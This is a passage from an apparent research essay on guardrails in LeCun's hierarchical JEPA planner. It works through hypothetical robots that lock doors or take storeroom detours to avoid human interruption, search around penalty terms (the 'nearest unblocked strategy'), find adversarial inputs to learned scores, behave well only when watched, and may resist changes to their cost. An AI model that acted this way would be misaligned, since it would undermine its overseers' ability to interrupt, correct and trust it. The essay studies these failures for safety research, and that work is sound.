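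LeCun is also right that there is an upper limit. If costs can't go below zero, no subgoal can reduce the total cost by more than what that total would be without it. But the top-level cost can have several terms, and a convergent subgoal may lower many of them at once. Suppose a robot has five built-in objectives, and being switched off would add 0.3 to the cost of each. Staying on then lowers the total cost by 1.5, which is more than any one objective contributes and enough to outweigh a built-in penalty of 1 for pushing a person.

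The orangutans that LeCun cited are weak evidence for his claim. A solitary animal may gain little from dominating others, in which case the planning account would also predict a weak drive to dominate. To support LeCun's claim, we would need an animal that had much to gain from domination, could work out how to achieve it, and still made little effort to.

In the same exchange, LeCun said that laws control people by creating instrumental subgoals such as "don't steal", which people adopt to avoid punishment. If laws work this way, instrumental subgoals must sometimes be strong enough to overcome the desires people are born with.

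A subgoal also reaches the level below with no indication of how much it matters. Suppose the top level of an H-JEPA-style planner includes buying a newspaper at the station in its plan, which lowers the plan's cost by only 0.01. The level below receives the newspaper as a state to reach, just as it would receive catching the last train home, and the robot may push through a crowd for either. Dayan and Hinton wanted managers to learn what their orders cost to carry out, which would let a manager stop asking for the newspaper if getting it cost too much. H-JEPA's top level doesn't get this information before it commits to a subgoal. It can drop the newspaper when it next replans, but the robot may already have knocked somebody over by then.

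## How guardrail terms enter a plan and what they can see

The robot that knocks somebody over on its way to buy a newspaper has no term in its cost function that penalizes pushing people. Its designers could add one, but it wouldn't prevent harms they hadn't thought of, and it might not even stop the robot from pushing people.

### Penalties and constraints

Suppose a plan $a$ has $H$ steps, and the world model predicts that it leads through the states $\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_H$. Let $C(a)$ be the task cost of the plan. Each guardrail $j$ has a function $g_j$, which is zero in acceptable states and positive in harmful ones, and a weight $w_j$. A *soft penalty* adds the weighted harm in every predicted state to the task cost:

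$$\min_a\; C(a)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,g_j(\hat s_t).$$

A *hard constraint* removes harmful plans from the search instead:

$$\min_a\; C(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_j(\hat s_t)\le 0\ \text{ for every } j \text{ and } t .$$

For example, the parcel robot can fetch the parcel and accept a 10% chance that somebody will interrupt it (plan A), or it can lock the door first (plan B). Suppose a guardrail adds 0.05 for each step that the door shuts somebody out, which comes to 0.5 over the ten steps of the errand.

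| Cost of failure | Plan A | Plan B without the penalty | Plan B with the penalty | Planner's choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.62 | A |
| 100 | 10.10 | 0.12 | 0.62 | B |

To prevent plan B, the penalty has to exceed what locking the door saves, which is 0.08 when failure costs 1 and 9.98 when it costs 100. A penalty of 0.5 is too small once failure costs more than 5.2. A hard constraint against shutting people out would rule out plan B regardless of the cost of failure.

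LeCun's Harvard slides show guardrails as costs on each predicted state. The planner minimises these together with the task cost, so they are soft penalties. But his statement to Bengio that the system "must" abide by its guardrails describes hard constraints, or penalties so large that nothing can outweigh them.

Even immutable guardrail terms can be outweighed if the configurator raises the weights on other costs. If it multiplied the errand's cost by 7, plan A would cost 1.40 and plan B 1.34, including the penalty, so the robot would choose plan B and lock the door even though the guardrail term had not changed. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, an online commentary on the 2022 paper, notes that LeCun specifies neither the guardrail terms nor how the configurator would learn to adjust them.

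Designers can make a penalty work like a constraint by setting its weight above the most cost a violation could save. For a single errand, that maximum is the cost of failure. For a robot that can incur a cost of up to 1 per step indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.9999, it is about 10,000. But a weight this large also magnifies errors in the guardrail term. If $g_j$ were wrongly 0.001 in a harmless state, that state would add 10 to the cost, and the robot might avoid ordinary work.

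A constraint also has to specify how to treat uncertain harm, since almost any plan carries some risk. In his slides, LeCun says that a planner could consider the average case or the worst case. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that such rules are not interchangeable. Suppose one plan is certain to cause a harm of size 1, and another has a 1% chance of causing a harm of size 100. A limit of 1 on the average harm allows both plans. A rule that the probability of any harm must be below 2% allows only the second plan, and a limit of 10 on the worst possible harm allows only the first.

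### When no plan satisfies the constraint

Sometimes every available plan violates a constraint. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from people, and somebody walks up to within 0.6 metres while the robot's back is against a wall. Even standing still violates the constraint. The planner then needs another rule to decide what to do, and the choice of that rule can matter as much as the constraint.

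One option is to pick the plan with the smallest violation. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that does this. It samples many plans in a learned world model and estimates the safety cost of each. If enough plans meet the limit, it ranks those by how well they do the task. Otherwise, it ignores the task and ranks all the plans by safety cost.

The planner's choice depends on how the designers measure a violation. If the robot at the wall stands still for ten steps, it is 0.4 metres too close at each step, a total of 4 metres. Suppose it could instead push the person back, with distances of 0.3, 0 and 0.5 metres over three steps and 1 metre after that. The shortfalls would be 0.7, 1 and 0.5 metres, a total of 2.2, so a planner that minimises the total will push. A planner that minimises the largest single shortfall will stand still, because 0.4 is less than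 1.

Another planner, from *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026), turns the constraint back into a penalty. Its solver uses *slack variables*, which let a plan break the safety rule but penalize it for doing so. If the final plan uses no slack and meets the other conditions, the planner certifies it as feasible in the model. Otherwise, it reports that it found no feasible plan nearby. The method has no separate emergency action, so the robot carries out the first step of whatever plan the solver returns, certified or not.

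*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for parking vehicles that avoids the problem by always keeping a way to stop. The planner accepts a stretch of driving only if it predicts that the vehicle could still brake to a safe halt afterwards. If a new plan fails this check, the planner falls back on the last stopping plan that passed. If the initial stopping plan fails, it reports failure and produces no plan.

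Stopping is a good fallback for a car among parked cars, but less so for a car on a motorway or a robot holding a hot pan. A rule that requires stopping can also make it useful for a planner to keep people away. If the parcel robot must halt whenever somebody comes near, and halting makes the errand fail, a visitor is as bad for the plan as an interruption. With a 10% chance of a visitor, the calculation is the same as before, and locking the door is again the better plan unless a guardrail also forbids that.

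### What each level's guardrail can see

LeCun wants guardrails "at every level" of a hierarchical planner. His slide of the trip from New York to Paris shows separate guardrails for each of the two levels, but not what they would check.

A guardrail at a given level can use only that level's latent state. If a harmful situation and a harmless one have the same latent state, the guardrail must give them the same score, so it will either forbid the harmless one or allow the harmful one. Wang and colleagues add that a detail can be irrelevant to the task and still matter for safety, so a latent state that is good enough for planning may not be good enough for a guardrail.

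Zhang and colleagues measured what information each level of H-JEPA keeps. They trained four-level models, froze them, and then trained small networks, called *probes*, to recover properties of the scene from each level's latent state. They scored each probe by its squared error relative to the variance of the property. A score of 0 means perfect recovery, and 1 means the probe did no better than always guessing the average.

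The probes recovered the maze robot's pose and the wandering dot's position less well at each higher level, while the planner's own position stayed easy to find at all four. When the team turned latent states back into pictures, the wandering dot faded at the higher levels.

The second level lost little in scenes where the fastest parts changed less than twice as fast as the slowest, and lost more where the gap was wider. This correlation comes from a few environments, but it is consistent with a training method that favours predictable features.

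A learned guardrail, like a probe, is a network that reads the latent state, so a quantity that a probe cannot recover is a poor basis for a guardrail at that level. The probe's failure does not prove that the information is gone, because a larger network might still find it.

A high-level guardrail checks long-range predictions that lack detail, and a low-level one checks detailed predictions that cover only a short time. Both could therefore miss a harm that can be recognised only by combining the two. Suppose the designers of a kitchen robot have named "hot liquid within a child's reach" as a hazard. The high level predicts that the children will be home in ten minutes, but its latent state does not record which way the pan's handle points. The low level represents the handle but predicts only the next few seconds, when the kitchen is still empty, so neither guardrail detects the hazard.

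This example is an inference from how the levels work. H-JEPA had no guardrail terms, so its experiments do not show whether guardrail terms would miss harms in this way. Some evidence suggests that a detailed view alone is not enough. Huang and colleagues compared their system with a planner that used the true simulator instead of a learned model. They report that this kind of planning struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles because it looked only a short way ahead and had no critic for later safety costs.

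The gap is probably narrower for instrumental subgoals than for accidents. The direction of the pan's handle doesn't help lower the cost at any level, so the planner's predictions can leave it out. But the parcel robot locks the door because locking it lowers the predicted cost. If the model predicted the same states with the door locked and unlocked, the two plans would differ only in effort, and the robot would leave the door alone. An instrumental subgoal must therefore usually change the predictions at the level that chose it, and a guardrail at that level can check for the change.

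The trace may show only the benefit. The top level can prefer the locked door by predicting that nobody will interrupt the errand, without predicting that somebody will be stuck outside in the cold. A guardrail against interfering with interruptions could use that prediction, but one against leaving people in the cold could not. The top level might also set only an undisturbed room as the subgoal and leave the method to the level below, whose guardrail would then have to detect the harm in a prediction that covers only a few seconds.

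### Planners that kept to stated limits

Guardrails already work well in small planners when designers can express the hazard in measurable quantities. *SafeDreamer* provided early evidence in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals without hitting things. One version had 94.3% lower safety costs than the earlier system LAMBDA, with similar task performance. That version used its world model to train a policy, not to plan before each action, so it is closer to LeCun's reactive Mode-1 than to his planner. Other versions planned at every step.

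Some versions of *SafeDreamer* also adjust the penalty's weight automatically. In simplified form, with $\lambda$ as the weight, $D$ as the safety cost observed, $b$ as the limit and $\mu$ as the size of each adjustment,

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\mu\,(D-b)\}.$$

The weight rises as long as the cost exceeds the limit. If the parcel robot kept locking people out because failure cost 100, the weight would keep rising until the total penalty passed 9.98 and the robot stopped. Nobody has to guess the right weight, but the weight can rise only after the robot has caused the harm during training and something has recorded it.

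Younger's planner limits how fast a robot may approach a hazard. If $h_k$ is the predicted distance that remains at step $k$ beyond a required buffer, each step must satisfy

$$h_{k+1}\ge(1-0.05)\,h_k .$$

A robot with 1 metre to spare may use up at most 5 centimetres of it in the next step. The solver can use this rule to steer the search, whereas planners that sample at random only score or reject plans they have already drawn. When safe plans are rare, they may not draw any. On two navigation tasks, Younger's method had fewer violations than sampling planners that drew 128 times as many plans in the same time, though the difference was not statistically significant. It was much less safe without a small sampled plan as a starting point.

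The strongest results come from *JEPA-Shield*, which appeared in November 2026. It uses a frozen LeWorldModel, the same kind of single-level model that forms the lowest level of H-JEPA. To check safety using physical positions instead of latent distances, Kim and colleagues trained one network to turn the model's latent predictions into the vehicle's future motion, and another to mark unsafe areas in the current camera image.

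They then measured how wrong the motion predictions were on 1,000 recorded drives kept out of training. For each drive, they took the largest error at any point, scaled so that errors at different times and in different quantities were comparable. They used the 951st smallest of these 1,000 numbers as a bound, a method called *conformal prediction*. If a new drive resembles the recorded ones, its errors will stay within the bound at least 95% of the time. The planner widens each predicted path by the bound and accepts a plan only if every position in the widened paths is safe.

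The planner was tested on 96 parking tasks in each of three settings: a simulated car, a simulated tractor with a trailer, and a car in a photorealistic copy of a real car park. A run counted as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or, if it had a trailer, jackknifed.

| Planner | Success, car | Success, tractor-trailer | Success, photorealistic car | Unsafe runs, tractor-trailer |
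|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned safety score with a large penalty | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% | 41.7% |
| Physical positions, no shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% | 34.4% |
| Shield without widened paths | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% | Some |
| Full *JEPA-Shield* | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% | 0% |

The full system had no violations in 288 runs. The planner with a learned safety score and a finite penalty had unsafe runs in all three settings, from 12.5% with the photorealistic car to 41.7% with the trailer. The two planners also differ in what they predict, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of using a hard constraint instead of a soft penalty. The second row of the table helps separate the effects. For the trailer, predicting physical positions greatly improved success but removed few of the unsafe runs, and the shield removed the rest.

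Zero violations in 288 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The formal guarantee is weaker, at 95%, and applies only to a plan that the vehicle carries out without replanning. It also assumes that the obstacles stay still and the map of unsafe areas is conservative. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) describes a related planner for latent world models that, according to Kim and colleagues, also allows for errors in predicting the constraints.

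These parking tasks test the guardrails less severely than the parcel errand would. A collision rarely helps a driver park, and an unsafe run could not count as a success, so making the planner safer also helped it succeed. In the parcel errand, by contrast, a guardrail against locking the door would raise the robot's lowest expected cost from 0.12 to 0.20. The parking planner also looked only about 5 to 6 seconds ahead, and it had a single level, so the results do not test guardrails at several levels.

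### A missing hazard and an underestimated one

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a planner can satisfy its guardrails and still cause harm. Its designers may have left the hazard out of the cost, or they may have included it but the planner underestimates it.

If the parcel robot has no term for shutting people out, better predictions will not stop it from locking the door. Suppose it has the penalty of 0.5, and the probability that somebody needs the door is 0.90. With an accurate model, the expected penalty is 0.45, which raises the cost of plan B to 0.57, so the robot leaves the door unlocked. If the model's estimate is only 0.10, the expected penalty is 0.05, plan B costs 0.17, and the robot locks the door.

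More data or a better model could correct the second mistake, but correcting the first requires changing the cost. An observer who sees the locked door needs the robot's records of what it predicted and how it scored each plan to tell which mistake occurred. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend tracing a failure back to the earliest error. They also warn that a plan can stay within a limit inside the model even if the model mispredicts the harm or the limit omits harms that matter.

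An underestimated hazard is more dangerous in a planner than in a system that only forecasts, because the planner's search selects plans that score well. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent. If the search evaluates 400 harmful plans, each with a lower task cost than any safe plan, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.999^{400}$, or about 33%. If any do, the search will choose one of them. With 3,000 such plans, the number that HWM samples in each round, the chance is about 95%.

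Conformal prediction does not fully solve this problem. Kim and colleagues measured errors on the recorded actions of expert drivers and controllers, but a search may select plans with unusually large errors. They acknowledge that the guarantee holds for the chosen plan only if that plan is statistically similar to the recorded drives. The clean record in 288 runs suggests that the search did not find serious errors in these parking tasks, but a more powerful search in a less familiar setting might find them.

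### Byrnes's objection to a fixed, learned score

Distances and trailer angles are easy to define, but LeCun's list of guardrails also includes empathy and subservience, for which nobody has a formula. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, asks what code the intrinsic cost would need for them. LeCun's 2022 paper gives only short suggestions, such as lowering the cost when people nearby show joy, so Byrnes fills in the details.

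In Byrnes's version, people rate frames of a robot's video from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Designers train a network, which he calls the Prosociality Score Model, to predict a weighted average of these ratings. They then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

He argues that the planner will seek out situations far outside the frozen network's training data, and that the network will have to score them. In his example, an AI finds that films of happy people lower its cost, starts editing such films, and discovers that certain odd textures make the network give absurdly good scores. Researchers call such inputs *adversarial examples*. They usually come from an attacker, but here the system's own search produces them.

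The trainable critic has a similar weakness. It estimates future intrinsic cost from past experience, and a very capable planner could consider plans unlike anything in that experience. If the critic mistakenly gives such a plan an unusually low cost, the search will favour it. Byrnes says that, from the inside, the plan would look like a brilliant new solution.

Byrnes's argument does not show that a fixed score must fail. *JEPA-Shield* also has learned parts that stay fixed during planning, and it stayed within its limits. But its designers could measure the errors against true positions, and the planner could do little except drive. Empathy has no agreed true value to measure against, and Byrnes is concerned with systems capable enough to invent new technology. His objection is therefore strongest against the guardrails that LeCun describes most vaguely.

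An immutable cost prevents people from correcting an error in it, even after the planner has started to exploit that error. But if people may change the cost, the planner might gain from preventing the change, for the same reasons it might prevent an interruption.

### Proposed repairs

One commenter on Byrnes's post noted that the intrinsic cost would receive latent states, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the score more reliable in new situations, but he thought it would make labelling harder, since people would have to judge lists of numbers whose meaning they don't know. The latent states would also change as the world model learned, while the way they were scored stayed fixed, so a number that once indicated pain might later indicate something else.

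Kim and colleagues avoid this by freezing the world model too, which would severely limit a system meant to keep learning. Roman Leventov, another commenter, suggested treating immutability as very slow learning. People would update the cost cautiously between versions of the system, and the higher levels of the world model would change slowly enough for people to keep up. He thought those levels might have to stay nearly the same for five years at a time.

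Another possible repair is to penalize plans unlike the training data, so that the search has less room to find errors. HWM and H-JEPA already use a mild version of this by limiting macro-actions to familiar ranges. Byrnes thinks the idea is promising but does not know how to make it work, because the obvious versions would also stop the system from learning new things or doing research.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023) proposes an "Altruism Controller", a module that records how much each kind of cost term usually contributes to plans at each level and in each situation. For instance, a robot's hand movements might normally depend on saving power, while its plans for the day depend mostly on keeping people happy. If cost terms for power or resources suddenly dominated a plan for the day, the controller would make the system replan at a higher level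 or reconfigure the actor.

The controller could catch a built-in drive that has grown too strong, but it seems poorly suited to instrumental subgoals. The parcel robot locks the door to lower the delivery term in its cost, which has no term for control over people. The controller would detect that the delivery term was driving the plan, as it does on every errand. To catch the locked door, it would have to examine the predicted states as well as the cost terms. Leventov concedes that the controller could fail unexpectedly or that the robot could tamper with it, but says that other practical approaches to alignment offer no guarantee either.

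He also suggests adding many separate judges to the critic, trained to assess whether a plan shows good ethics, sound science, an understanding of psychology and so on. If two judges each missed one harmful plan in a thousand and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a million, and the chance that any of 3,000 harmful plans got through would fall from 95% to 0.3%. But judges that read the same latent states and learned from similar data will tend to make the same mistakes, and Wang and colleagues warn of such failures in systems whose parts share data and representations. More basically, a commenter on Leventov's post had no idea what code would implement a judge of good ethics, even if only one person's opinion of good ethics counted.

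Leventov's longer follow-up, *Aligning an H-JEPA agent* (2023), describes how to train the planner on plans from a language-model system that already behaves well. The designer then has to build that system instead of writing the guardrail. Leventov later agreed that anyone who had such a system would have little reason to also train the planner.

*Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* proposes a check outside the cost. Because LeCun's system predicts the states its plan will lead to, people could inspect those states before it acts and block the plan if any of them is catastrophic. They would need to understand the latent states to do this, and some commenters on the post doubted that they could.

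If the planner responds to a blocked plan by submitting the next-best one until one passes, the check becomes part of the search, and the planner will eventually find the check's mistakes just as it would find those of a guardrail term. If a blocked plan instead stops the robot until a person has reviewed the problem, the planner gets only one attempt before each review. However, each false alarm would delay the robot, and a planner that could predict those delays would have a reason to choose plans the check was unlikely to block.

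## Subgoals that no guardrail term describes

Suppose the parcel robot's guardrail works as its designers intended. It adds 0.5 to the cost of plan B, in which the robot locks the door so that nobody can interrupt the errand, and the planner drops that plan. The planner may then find a plan C instead of returning to plan A, in which the robot simply fetches the parcel. Plan C takes 3 extra steps through a storeroom where the person can hardly reach the robot, which lowers the chance of interruption from 0.10 to 0.01.

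| Plan | Steps | Cost of steps | Expected cost of failure | Guardrail penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fetch the parcel | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B: lock the door first | 12 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| C: go through the storeroom | 13 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.14 |

The planner picks plan C. The door stays open, so the guardrail adds nothing to the plan's cost, and a hard constraint against shutting people out would not exclude the plan either. The guardrail helps in that the person can now come and go, but they are hardly more able to stop the robot than under plan B.

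The designers could add another term for the storeroom. The planner might then send the person a message calling them to the front door. This plan takes 4 extra steps and leaves a 0.02 chance of interruption, so it costs 0.16. The planner will choose an evasive plan only if it costs less than plan A's 0.20, which limits such plans to 19 steps. But a robot that can move in four directions has about 275 billion possible sequences of 19 moves, and the designers would have to recognise in advance every one that evades the person.

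### The nearest unblocked strategy

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this pattern the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Arbital's article of the same name illustrates it with an AI whose goal is human happiness. When the programmers discover that it plans to give people heroin, they add a penalty for doing so. The AI turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that the penalties don't cover, then to paying humans to administer heroin, then to advertising the drug. Each penalty works until the AI becomes capable enough to find the next option. Eventually it finds a way to make people's brains produce opiates on their own, and by then the programmers can no longer edit its goal.

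The word "nearest" can mislead, because plans B and C look quite different, with one involving a lock and the other a detour. Both have a lower chance of interruption, which is what made plan B attractive. A penalty on one way of avoiding interruption doesn't remove that advantage from the others.

Some planners will not show this pattern. If the building had one corridor and the robot could not contact the person, blocking plan B would leave only plan A. Arbital gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a designer who forbids the centre square can check the whole board and confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess is too large to check that way, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep revising its definition of a good position. A robot in a home would have many more options than a tic-tac-toe player and no exact definition of acceptable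 behaviour.

A weak search hides the problem. If the planner considers only plans of up to 12 steps, it will miss plan C, and the guardrail on the door will seem to have worked. Letting it consider 13 steps will then change its behaviour even though the cost is the same. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan et al., 2021) reports similar changes in trained agents that differed in network size, how finely they could choose their actions and how noisy their observations were. More capable agents typically scored higher on a faulty reward and lower on the true one, and in some cases the behaviour changed abruptly at a threshold.

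A broad enough term can cover plans that nobody listed. Suppose the designers add a cost of 1 per unit of probability for any reduction in the chance of interruption. Plan B then has a cost of 0.22 even without the guardrail on the door, plan C has a cost of 0.23, and the plan with the message has a cost of 0.24, so the planner returns to plan A. But the same term would also penalize a robot for working so considerately that nobody wanted to interrupt it.

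In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted the argument but doubted it would matter. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximises one thing and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because the approach looks "totally doomed". LeCun's planner, which minimises a task cost plus guardrail terms, comes close to this design. LeCun could answer that subservience and empathy are broad terms rather than ad hoc ones. If they worked, they would cover plan C, but nobody has written them yet.

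In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) also object that, as long as obstructing people would still lower the cost, the planner keeps searching for ways to do it that the penalty misses. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop it from burning bread. In their view, designers should not run a search that would harm them if it succeeded, even if they expect it to fail.

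They also cite an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. To their surprise, one of the solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

### What happens to things the cost leaves out

The errand involves one omitted harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens in general to the things people value when a system's objective omits them. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people are better off with more of each. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes and rises with each one it includes. The attributes compete for limited resources, each has a minimum value, and the robot keeps increasing its objective as far as it can.

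Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by reducing it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so it would not yet have settled on a final state.

Their example is a system that ranks posts for users. People care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total benefit is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement into the objective, because these are easier to measure. Suppose these two start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below 0:

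| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's score | Total benefit to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps at first because revenue and engagement start low. After the second row, its score keeps rising while the total benefit falls. The last step is the worst trade-off, since it removes the remaining 2 points of diversity and well-being and raises the score by about 0.14 points.

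Adding diversity to the objective helps in this example. The system ends with 5.77 for each of the three attributes in its objective, and the total benefit is 17.3, which is higher than at the start. But well-being, which the objective omits, still falls to 0. The second theorem assumes that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or bad. Under that assumption, if even one omitted attribute can fall far enough, the system will eventually bring the total benefit below any given level.

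One concern in NeurIPS's summary of the peer reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was whether the paper's results apply to real settings. They do not fit every planner in LeCun's programme. The theorems assume an objective that always rewards having more, whereas HWM minimises its distance to a goal picture, and that distance cannot fall below zero. Once the cup is in place, HWM gains nothing by taking resources from anything else. The theorems fit better when a cost covers an indefinite future, as it does for the robot that collects spare batteries. Some tasks fall in between because their chance of success can always rise a little further, so a planner may keep taking small amounts from whatever its cost leaves out.

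### Changing the objective in time

The same paper also shows how people can get good results from an incomplete objective by changing it as they go. At regular intervals, they look at the state of the world, then give the robot a new objective, keep the old one or switch the robot off.

The people decide what to include by comparing *sensitivities*. If $U$ is the total benefit and $K$ measures the use of resources, the sensitivity of attribute $s_i$ is

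$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial K/\partial s_i},$$

or how much people gain per unit of resources spent on it. In the example this equals $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right two. When all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal. Beyond that point, diversity and well-being matter more, and the old objective does harm.

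Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the objective contains the most sensitive attributes, any small improvement in the robot's score also benefits people. The proof assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for something in its objective. An inefficient robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the safest policy would be to switch it off at once. People can combine these improvements if they update the objective before the robot leaves the region where the result holds.

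The robot's speed multiplied by the time between updates must therefore stay below a limit. Suppose the ranking system raises revenue and engagement by 1 each per week. A review every two weeks would catch it at the end of week 4, when the total benefit is 20. If the first review came after seven weeks, the benefit would be 14.1, below its starting value. If the system worked seven times as fast, even a weekly review would come too late.

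This guarantee requires people to see the whole state of the world and know how much they value every attribute, including the ones they leave out of the robot's objective. It can help a designer who knows about community well-being but cannot put it into a formula, though it does not help with a harm that nobody has thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the robot must also not hinder people from changing its objective.

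### Adding terms after a fault

In the 2019 exchange recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun said that competent designers would have a way to add terms against "previously-unforeseen bad behavior". He accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and concluded that people must be able to update objectives. His case therefore depends on those updates rather than on a complete list of guardrails.

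The ranking example partly supports LeCun, because timely changes turn a harmful objective into a useful one. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee applies when people change the objective before it does harm, and under LeCun's proposal, handlers would add a term after the bad behaviour appears. That is acceptable when the harm is small or reversible, such as a person being unable to get into a room, but not when the first occurrence kills someone.

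People also have to notice the fault. Suppose a robot runs ten errands a day, always by plan C, and its owner notices one detour in 500. The fault then goes unnoticed for 50 days on average. If writing, testing and installing a new term takes another 30 days, the robot makes about 800 detours before the fix. With a fleet of 1,000 such robots, someone notices the fault in little more than an hour on average, but the fleet makes about 300,000 detours while the designers prepare the fix.

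Repeated fixes may make the remaining faults harder to notice. Designers add terms for the behaviour they see, so the plans that remain are disproportionately those they don't see. Retaliation had a similar effect on the errand robot, making a locked door more attractive when the person was out.

LeCun cited Facebook as an example of successful correction. The company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both are right about the episode, which shows that people can correct a large system while it is running, but that billions of people may use the system before it is corrected.

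Bengio argued that as agents become more powerful, they find it easier to exploit a gap in their objectives, and each gap does more damage, so people have less time to react. Earlier in the exchange, he had worried that AI systems might one day foil people's attempts to set their objectives. LeCun replied that people could build similarly powerful AI systems to set those objectives, much like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one network judges the output of another as both learn. Such a judge might also keep pace with a fast planner. But Bengio pointed out that discriminators tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a fixed one does not work. The judge would have to keep learning, and somebody would also have to notice its mistakes.

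Even a fault that people notice quickly may be hard to fix. Byrnes argues that designers could not easily patch a learned score for empathy even if they could reproduce its failure on their own computers, because the score would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that errors can persist through updates.

Adding a term can also create a new fault. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a slight reward for a means can lead an agent to abandon the end. Suppose the parcel robot keeps running out of power, so its designers lower its cost by 0.05 for each step it spends at the charger. Delivering a parcel lowers the cost by 1 but takes 50 steps away from the charger. Staying at the charger for those 50 steps would lower the cost by 2.5, so the robot never delivers anything.

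Designers can find some faults before release. In his Harvard slides, LeCun proposes solving the alignment problem through "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". Planners suit this method because designers can give them thousands of imagined situations and examine the plans without carrying them out. A simulated person and a simulated door would be enough to expose plan B. Exposing plan C would require a simulated building with a storeroom and a search as powerful as the one in the finished product.

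### The comparison with laws

In his slides, LeCun compares designing objectives to making laws, which societies have long revised as problems arise. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly compare designing AI systems to writing contracts. Contract writers, like AI designers, have to turn their intentions into rules that leave things out.

The comparison with laws also shows how guardrails could fail. Companies do respond to new laws, as LeCun says, but Arbital points out that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often switch to something very similar that is barely legal. Russell gave fossil-fuel companies as a harder case. By his account, they foresaw global warming five decades ago and campaigned successfully against corrective measures. LeCun conceded that laws sometimes fail to control corporations and governments,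 and called this a more immediate threat to human existence than AI.

People who find a gap in a contract often leave it alone because they care about their reputation or the other party. A planner with a fixed cost has no such reason unless its designers put one into the cost. However, as LeCun noted, designers can change a machine's objective directly, which no legislature can do to a citizen. To improve both cases, Bengio suggested penalizing companies for harming the common good even when they break no explicit law. A machine trained to value the common good might likewise handle unforeseen cases better than one that follows a list of rules. But the common good is another broad term, and its usefulness depends on how well designers can measure harm.

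### Immutable guardrails and revisable ones

LeCun's plan to add guardrail terms conflicts with his later demand that nobody change the intrinsic cost. According to Meta AI, that cost includes penalties for violating hard-coded constraints on behaviour. There is good reason to forbid changes, since anyone who can add a guardrail to a cost can also remove one.

The two positions are compatible if "immutable" describes a finished system and designers revise the cost between versions. Trial and error would then happen mostly before release. A fault that appeared later would remain in every existing robot until someone replaced the robot or its software. LeCun also wants the main AI platforms to be open source, with shared guardrails. A corrected version would then protect only the people who installed it, and the faulty one would remain available.

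In 2019 LeCun also suggested giving autonomous systems an objective with a trainable part, so that their handlers could teach them to behave. The trainable critic in his later design can't do this alone, because it learns to forecast the intrinsic cost. Suppose the handlers adjust the critic so that it forecasts a high cost for plan C. The robot has recorded little discomfort from plan C, so further training will move the forecast back down.

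The fixed cost could instead depend on people's reactions. The passages that Byrnes quotes from the 2022 paper suggest that a robot might find human praise rewarding. If disapproval also raised the intrinsic cost, handlers could scold the robot for taking the storeroom route, and the critic would learn to predict the added cost. Handlers could then correct unforeseen behaviour without changing the cost function. But the robot could also avoid the scolding by taking that route only when nobody was watching.

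### When a planner would resist a revision

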